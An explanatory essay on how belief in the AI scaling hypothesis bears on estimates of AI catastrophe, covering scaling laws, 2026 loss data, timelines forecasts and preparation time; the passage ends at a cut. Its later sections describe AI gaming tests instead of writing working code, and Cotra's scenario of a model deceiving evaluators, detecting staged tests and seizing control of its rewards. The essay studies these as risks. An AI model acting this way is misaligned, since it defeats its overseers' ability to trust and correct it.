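# Whether belief in the scaling hypothesis raises or lowers estimates of AI catastrophe

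## The scaling hypothesis and the catastrophe estimates it can change

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing kinds of neural network will reach human-level and greater intelligence if given enough size, data and computing power. In 2020 few AI researchers held it. It has since shaped how the largest AI companies spend their money, and many of the people who hold it also give a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Accepting the hypothesis could raise or lower that probability, because it gives someone reason to expect powerful AI soon, in a form that nobody designed in detail, but also to expect gradual progress that outsiders can watch. Which way an estimate should move depends partly on what exactly the hypothesis claims and partly on which estimate is meant.

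### Training, compute and loss

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little until the network does better at a measured task. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the arithmetic with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The error is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. Averaging these errors over a whole text gives the loss.

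Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. After training, the model can also use more compute to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer.

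### The strong and the weak form

The writer Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Although its architecture was two years old, it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built into it.

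The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compared this to human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains. Gwern attributed the weak form to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The weak form holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, needs great size and that each of its components can grow. But researchers must still invent the right components one by one, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module.

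Someone who believes the strong form can guess when AGI will arrive from how fast compute is growing, but someone who believes the weak form must also wait for inventions whose timing nobody can predict. Gwern thought DeepMind's route, which needs such inventions, would probably take another decade or two even if all went well.

The argument for the strong form starts from what a perfect predictor of text would have to know. Gwern measures error in bits per character, not the per-token loss used above. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, spelling and vocabulary to 3 or 4, and associations between words to about 2. After that, even deep knowledge brings only tiny gains. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach roughly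 0.7. Gwern argues that the gap between models and people consists of everything the models still fail to grasp, from physical cause and effect to other people's motives, so only real understanding could close it. Before GPT-3, Gwern did not find this argument convincing, because it could have been true in principle but useless in practice if the last fractions of a bit had required more text than exists or impossibly large models.

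### The scaling law

GPT-3 was persuasive partly because its loss landed where earlier trends had pointed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a power law as model size, data and compute grow. A power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, puts it, appears as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The formula that Gwern used for compute is

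loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second kept up for a day, about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. With 1,000 times more compute the power term falls to about 0.484 and the loss to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes only about a tenth of the loss that remains, and halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute. The returns are steady, and they are expensive.

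Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the early scaling laws in 2022. Kaplan's group had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and comparatively little into more text. Hoffmann's group found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, with about the same training compute, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text. In a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern concluded that the largest existing models were undertrained and that developers would stop competing to add parameters for a while. Hoffmann's equation also includes a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Gwern's formula lacks this constant, so its predicted loss eventually falls to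 zero, and it becomes less reliable the further it is extended.

The formula predicts loss and not abilities. Gwern asked what a further 30% drop after GPT-3 would bring, and answered: "I don't know."

### Where scaling stands in late 2026

For several years outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's own loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By Raschka's arithmetic, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next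 token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that fall is recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped steeply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.7. Falling to that level from 0.76 would take under five months at the new pace and almost three years at the old one.

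It is uncertain how reliable the steep line is. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the numbers. Mowshowitz reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch shows OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten. Anthropic's own curve, published on 4 December, fits this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly so, perhaps because it had never stopped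 falling before.

These charts are also limited because they plot loss against dates, while the scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, but neither company has supplied one. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a remark by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 calculations to train. That is under 320 times GPT-3's compute and less than a third of what Gwern's imagined successor would have used, which suggests that a plot against compute would be surprising. Better data and methods have evidently produced much of the improvement that the 2020 essay expected from size alone. This is compatible with the strong form of the hypothesis as a claim about the kind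 of network, but weakens it as a claim that only size matters.

Reinforcement learning has become a second source of AI progress, and pretraining loss does not measure its effect, as Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's reasoning training, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

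Trends over time are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception is a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the rate of improvement roughly doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025, and suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes.

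### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025, Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* argued that progress from scaling up reinforcement learning would soon slow. It starts from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times more compute at answering time, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. A later chart for o3 roughly matches this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. In pretraining, each GPT generation used about 100 times more compute than the last, and Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase to produce one such jump. He reasons that a model learns from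 every token it predicts in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it learns little more from a long attempt at a problem than whether it succeeded.

In this account, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were affordable because reinforcement learning started from almost no compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports, for example, that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, multiplying the cost by 5.5. Ord also thought pretraining had stalled. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay on the site of his institute, Oxford AIGI, describes a millionfold increase in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and little after that. The main way to turn compute into ability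 would then be to have models reason for longer when they answer, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

A year of evidence has supported some parts of this argument more than others, and the part about longer answers has held up well. METR researchers proposed in December 2026 that models differ in how effectively they use extra output, and that this skill can raise test scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes; Techkoll describes the proposal as a hypothesis. Ivanov's statistical study of openly downloadable models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is consistent with this. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Those gains came from outside pretraining, though the figure does not separate reinforcement learning from longer reasoning, and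 Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models. In the 2026 No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, OpenAI's Noam Brown objects to standard benchmark tables because they ignore how long a model may work on a question.

The claim about cost is weaker. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, so answers that are expensive today will soon be cheap.

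It remains open whether reinforcement learning follows a scaling law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the early stages of a training run can be used to predict how it will end, but that different methods level off at different ceilings. A year later, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted such laws but argued that none exist for arbitrary tasks. Ord's exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 therefore describes particular models on particular tests, and a better method could change it.

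His premise that pretraining had stalled has held up worst, if OpenAI's figures for 2026 are sound. This matters because pretraining affects the results of reinforcement learning. In a controlled setting, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss strongly predicts how well a model performs after reinforcement learning. Better pretraining may therefore increase the gains from the same amount of reinforcement learning. So someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis in late 2026 is relying on three uses of compute, and only pretraining has a scaling law with a long record.

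### Three estimates of catastrophe

People who state a probability of AI catastrophe may mean any of three quantities. The estimate by a date is the probability that a catastrophe happens before a given year. The estimate given AGI assumes that someone builds AGI and asks how likely catastrophe then is. The third is the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens. If one sets aside disasters caused by weaker AI, simple products connect them:

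estimate by a date = P(AGI before the date) × P(catastrophe before the date, given AGI before it)

probability ever = P(AGI ever) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

A hypothetical example shows how accepting the scaling hypothesis can change one estimate of catastrophe without changing others. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and that it would have a 10% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe. Their estimate of catastrophe is 4% by 2040, 10% given AGI, and 9% overall. If they then accept the scaling hypothesis and raise the chance of AGI by 2040 to 80%, changing nothing else, their estimate by 2040 doubles to 8% and the other two stay the same. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that AGI is more dangerous than it had seemed, and it is easy to make the same mistake when comparing one person's estimate by 2040 with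 another's estimate given AGI.

In practice, the estimate of catastrophe given AGI would probably change too, because it is an average over the ways AGI could come about. Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis puts more weight on AGI that comes soon and grows out of today's language models, and less on AGI that comes late from some unknown design, which changes the average if one is more dangerous than the other.

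The scaling hypothesis cannot by itself raise or lower estimates of catastrophe, because it is a claim about capability. The scaling law relates compute to loss, and it has no term for what a system will try to do with its abilities or for who will control it. Two people can agree on the whole curve and still disagree about whether the resulting machine would be safe. Gwern thought the hypothesis should affect judgements of risk, and complained in 2020 that AI researchers would offer the same public reassurance whether it was true or false. But it can affect those judgements only through five intermediate steps, each of which needs its own argument: AGI may arrive earlier and leave less time to prepare, it may come from training that nobody fully understands, its progress may be gradual and predictable, it may need amounts of computing power that are hard to hide, and it may grow out of language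 models that resemble the humans whose writing they learned from.

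## Earlier arrival and less time to prepare

The scaling hypothesis affects estimates of catastrophe most directly through the date of AGI, which forecasters who accept the hypothesis's strong form can try to calculate. An early date can bring AGI within the period that an estimate covers, and it leaves people less time to make AGI safe.

### From compute to a date

A forecaster first assumes that training AGI with today's methods would take a certain amount of compute. The next step is to extrapolate the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The date then follows by division:

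years until AGI = log(compute required ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning in a report on "biological anchors". The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so it can use a measurable quantity to address a vague question.

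To estimate the computation required, Cotra started from the human brain, which she assumed performs the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations per second. She guessed that a machine built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the scaling laws of the time implied it would need about 10^13 training examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 calculations, though Cotra's own central figure was ten times higher. If the model gets feedback only at the end of a task lasting about a day, or roughly 10^5 seconds, the total is 100,000 times larger.

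Cotra did not know which task length was right, so she spread her probability over short, medium and long ones. She also gave some weight to other estimates of the computation needed, ranging from the calculations one brain performs in 32 years of life (about 10^24) to those of all animal brains over the course of evolution (about 10^41). She left 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

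Cotra expected a dollar to buy twice as much compute every two and a half years, and algorithms to need half as much compute every two to three years. She thought the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double about every two years. In her median case, the compute needed for transformative AI would become available in 2052. She still gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

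### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

By 2026 the median looked about twenty years too late, although many of the assumptions behind it had held up. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to a later comparison by John Crox, it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

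Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because progress towards it seemed harder to optimise for directly. Alexander thinks AlexNet was a misleading guide, since researchers had already made the easy gains on that task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

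Under the formula, the error can shift the arrival of AGI by about ten years. Suppose AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3, which is roughly the distance in Cotra's model. At 3.6-fold growth a year, reaching that level takes about 22 years, until 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 12 years, until 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.) Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030.

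*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this partial defence, arguing that the compute requirement is the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produces them is sound, and more than 90% of the evolution yardstick consists of calculations by nematode worms. This is a fair criticism of the method, but at 10.7-fold annual growth, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about three years. The date would be off by decades only if the requirement were wrong by a vastly larger factor, or if no amount of compute were enough, in which case the scaling hypothesis itself would be false.

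A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offers a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had determined in advance which answer was respectable. Alexander replies that Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to use. Either way, Cotra largely accepted the scaling hypothesis in 2020 and still expected to wait about thirty years. The hypothesis makes it possible to calculate a date, but whether that date is early depends on growth rates that have to be estimated separately.

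### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also works with effective compute, but it estimates how much is needed from the performance of existing models instead of from brains. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally based its estimate on METR's time horizons, which measure the coding tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their method tracks the speed-up minus one, so a rise from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as one doubling.

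On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with this AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

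The main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues translated these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even in the fastest version of their August model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

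They then tried several ways of estimating a date from the new pace. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them projected the growth of AI's "research taste" in a straight line and reached the milestone in 2027 even without further acceleration. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

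These methods agree partly because most of them rely on the same estimate, which is uncertain. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of it, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

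METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The newest forecasts therefore depend not only on the scaling hypothesis but also on AI continuing to speed up AI research, even if compute grows no faster than before. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that such a feedback loop has a 10–20% chance of producing a very large jump within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and someone can fully accept the scaling hypothesis and still agree with him.

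The forecasters' own record suggests caution about the exact year. FutureSearch, a company that helped write the group's original forecast in April 2025, says that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coding had moved later, to late 2029, and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario of superintelligence in 2027, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But most other forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all expected slower progress than occurred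 over the 18 months to October 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates a lot. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence. It is hard to choose between 2027 and 2032, but both are far earlier than the 2052 median that the same kind of reasoning produced in 2020.

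### Moving probability into a window

How much earlier arrival raises the estimated chance of catastrophe by a given date depends on how far away that date is. Suppose someone accepts Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2031 and about 50% by 2050 (treating transformative AI and AGI as the same thing), and thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of quickly causing a catastrophe. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 1% by 2031 and about 5% by 2050. If they come to believe that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 95% chance by 2050, their 2031 estimate rises sevenfold to 7%, while their 2050 estimate nearly doubles to 9.5%.

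A long window limits this effect, because the probability that AGI arrives within it cannot exceed 100%. Someone who already thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 can at most double their estimate of catastrophe by that date by changing timelines alone. A sceptic who started at 10% could raise theirs up to tenfold. The same argument about timelines can therefore raise one person's estimate much more than another's, even if they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

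The effect can also reverse over time. Rapid growth in compute makes AGI most likely to arrive while that growth lasts, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute to slow. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, a believer in scaling would have more reason to lower their estimate for 2050 than someone who had always expected inventions to come at a steady rate.

### What fewer years of preparation cost

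Less time to prepare is a separate matter, because it can raise the risk given AGI. A simple model shows how. Suppose safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by 2% a year, where the odds are the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of avoiding it. This rate is invented. If AGI arrives after 5 years instead of 25, people lose 20 years of work, and the odds are higher by a factor of

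e^(0.02 × 20) = e^0.4 ≈ 1.5

If the risk would have been 10% after 25 years of preparation, it is about 14% after 5. The result depends heavily on the invented rate:

| Yearly cut in the odds (invented) | Factor by which losing 20 years raises the odds | Risk given AGI, if it would otherwise be 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 45% |

Evidence could narrow this range, though probably not by much. Researchers could train the same model with safety methods from different years and compare how often each version misbehaves. That would measure progress on failures that tests can detect, which may not be the ones that lead to catastrophe. Forecasters could also estimate the risk if AGI arrived in 2030, 2040 or 2050, which would show how much they think each year of delay changes it. But their estimates would reflect both the value of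 preparation and other differences between early and late AGI, such as how it works and who builds it.

Some kinds of preparation also don't reduce risk at a constant rate. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the leading companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing very powerful models. Fixing it would take at least months, and possibly six to 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A security project may give little protection until it is finished. Under the 2% model, getting AGI in 2027 instead of 2030 raises the odds by only about 6%. If several projects of this kind would be finished by 2030 but not by 2027, the increase could be much larger.

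Christiano seems to think that even one year of preparation matters. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. One expert's judgements cannot establish how quickly preparation reduces risk, but these do not fit a model in which a year of work has almost no effect on it.

### Whether early years count for less

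The strongest reason to think the penalty is small is that safety research done before powerful models exist may achieve little. Until a system exists, researchers can't run experiments on it and can only guess how it will fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary year of safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by 0.5% and a year with nearly human-level models cuts them by 20%. Losing 20 ordinary years then raises the odds by about a tenth, while losing one year with the stronger models raises them by a quarter.

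On these numbers, early AGI is only slightly more dangerous if the final stage lasts as long as it would with a later arrival. Some people expect it to last longer, because less spare compute would be available for an early takeoff. The November forecasts suggest it would be shorter. If AI automates AI research in 2027 and surpasses top experts at nearly everything within months, researchers lose the period when their work would have been most valuable.

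A similar argument applies to public understanding. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and one argument in the debate with Kokotajlo is that people would still not understand what is at stake if a pause came now. If governments act only after seeing very capable systems, extra decades without such systems would lead to less political preparation than one might expect from that much time. Governments would still need time to act after seeing the systems.

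AI can also do some of the safety research. If it speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, a shorter wait for AGI would not necessarily mean less safety research beforehand. Christiano's hope for controlling superintelligence rests largely on AI doing this research. Patel reports that he gives no single current approach better than even odds, and hopes that AIs will find a solution during the period of rapid progress. But people would have to trust the AIs that do this work. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and they warn against using a misaligned one to build its successors. Capabilities work may also be easier to speed up than safety work, because developers can quickly measure whether a model solves more problems, but not whether it is hiding its aims.

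Institutions do not speed up with AI the way research does. Legislatures have to debate laws, regulators have to hire staff, and governments have to negotiate with one another. If AI doubles the pace of research, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after what would once have been four years of progress. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong and respond. Faster safety research alone would not solve that problem.

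Early AGI could be safer in one way. If it arrives while only a few companies are close to building it, they may feel less pressure to rush than they would after rivals had spent another decade catching up. This depends on how long the leaders can keep their lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Christiano fears that if the company then slowed down for safety, someone else could use its stolen work to get ahead. Early arrival therefore reduces competition only if companies can keep their models secure, which they would have less time to learn to do.

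## Systems that are trained rather than designed

Time to prepare matters partly because developers cannot determine what a large neural network will try to do by inspecting it. If AI reaches human level through scaling, it will be a network of this kind, and many people see that as a reason to expect catastrophe no matter when AI reaches that level.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote, including their mistakes. Nobody writes the parameters of a neural network. Training sets each one by repeating a simple rule:

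new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

The slope measures how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so each step moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Chinchilla's training applied this rule to 70 billion parameters. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and how to score the output. Training then sets the parameters' values, with no labels to explain what each one does.

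Scaling makes this more serious because it lets developers improve a system without understanding it any better, as happened when GPT-3 gained an unplanned ability to learn from its prompt. A researcher who has to invent each component of an AGI must have at least some idea of what that component does. Under the strong form of the hypothesis, developers don't need to know this, so a system's capabilities can grow far beyond their understanding of it.

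A good training record also reveals less about a system's goals than one might expect. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 programming tasks and reward it whenever its code passes automatic tests. One model that could result tries to write working code. Another just tries to make the tests pass. If every test is sound, both earn 10,000 rewards. In terms of probability,

odds of goal A over goal B after training = odds before × (chance that A produces the record ÷ chance that B does)

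When both goals would produce the same record, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the record leaves the odds where they started. Those starting odds depend on which solutions training happens to find easily, and nobody knows how to calculate them. If 50 of the tests are faulty, so that only cheating passes them, the first model earns 9,950 rewards and the second still earns 10,000. Training then favours the wrong one. (A real network may have no single goal at all, only a bundle of habits, but the same reasoning applies to the habits.)

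In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted", which is a main part of their case. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that such systems violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions, even though they are code running on computers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

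Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The objection is fair when applied to the certainty of the book's conclusion. The metaphor of AI being grown explains why nobody chose an AI's goals, but breeders do not design dogs either, and most dogs are safe to live with. Showing that unchosen goals are dangerous requires a further argument about what training rewards.

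### Cotra's argument, premise by premise

Cotra, the forecaster behind the biological anchors report, made the most detailed version of that argument in 2022. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she argued that AI would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held. The first, a form of the scaling hypothesis, is that developers can reach transformative AI with an existing training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback and other scores on a wide range of tasks, by changing only the size of the model and the difficulty of the tasks. The second is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The third is that they work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought the scaling assumption plausible. She did not claim that the other two were true, and made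 them to see what would happen if nobody took special care.

Cotra's story follows a model called Alex, which a company trains to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a screen, and then to earn rewards on mathematics problems, games, software and business advice. She assumes this training produces a capable planner with a broad understanding of the world, since a model without those abilities could not transform science.

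Such a model would also understand its situation. Its training includes machine-learning research and a great deal of human feedback, so it would be about as obvious to the model that it is being trained as that dropped objects fall. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the grades.

That knowledge becomes dangerous because human evaluators make mistakes. If the medieval Church had trained Alex, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, Alex would have received more reward by hiding the discovery. When evaluators are wrong, biased or easily charmed, a model that tries to look good scores higher than an honest one. Cotra calls trying to look good in this way "playing the training game".

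Developers would notice some bad behaviour and try to remove it. They could hire more careful evaluators, ask Alex to explain its choices, or stage situations in which it might cheat and penalise it when it did. Cotra expects these measures to remove the great majority of everyday problems, but she doubts that they would make Alex honest, because they only change which behaviour scores best. Alex could still score well by manipulating careful evaluators more subtly and by working out which temptations are staged. At best, honesty would score as well as playing the training game, and only if developers eliminated every case in which Alex could see that deception would score higher.

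In the last step, the company puts many copies of Alex to work on research. They soon work faster than people can follow, so humans can judge them only by crude measures such as profits. The best way for Alex to keep its rewards high is then to seize control of them. Control would also help if Alex has learned to pursue some other goal. If an attempt fails and the company penalises it, Alex may learn only to wait for a better chance.

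The most doubtful step in the argument is from the behaviour that would earn the most reward to the behaviour that training produces. A model may learn honest habits early and try deception so seldom that training has little of it to reinforce. Cotra discusses the possibility that training naturally favours honesty but thinks it unwise to rely on it, because training would have to be powerful enough to create a brilliant scientist and yet fail in just the way that suits its developers. Another doubt is whether Alex would want permanent control. In Cotra's set-up, it learns to maximise reward only up to the end of the current task, so it would have to extend that aim far beyond anything it was rewarded for.

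Someone who accepts the scaling hypothesis has accepted only one of the three assumptions. If they agree with all of Cotra's reasoning and think there is a 30% chance that both of the other assumptions hold, the argument adds at least 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, to their estimate of a takeover. If they put that chance at 80%, it adds at least 40 points. Most of the disagreement between two believers in scaling could therefore be about how companies will behave. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a follow-up on Cold Takes, the blog that published Cotra's essay, makes an argument with the same structure, that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

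### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

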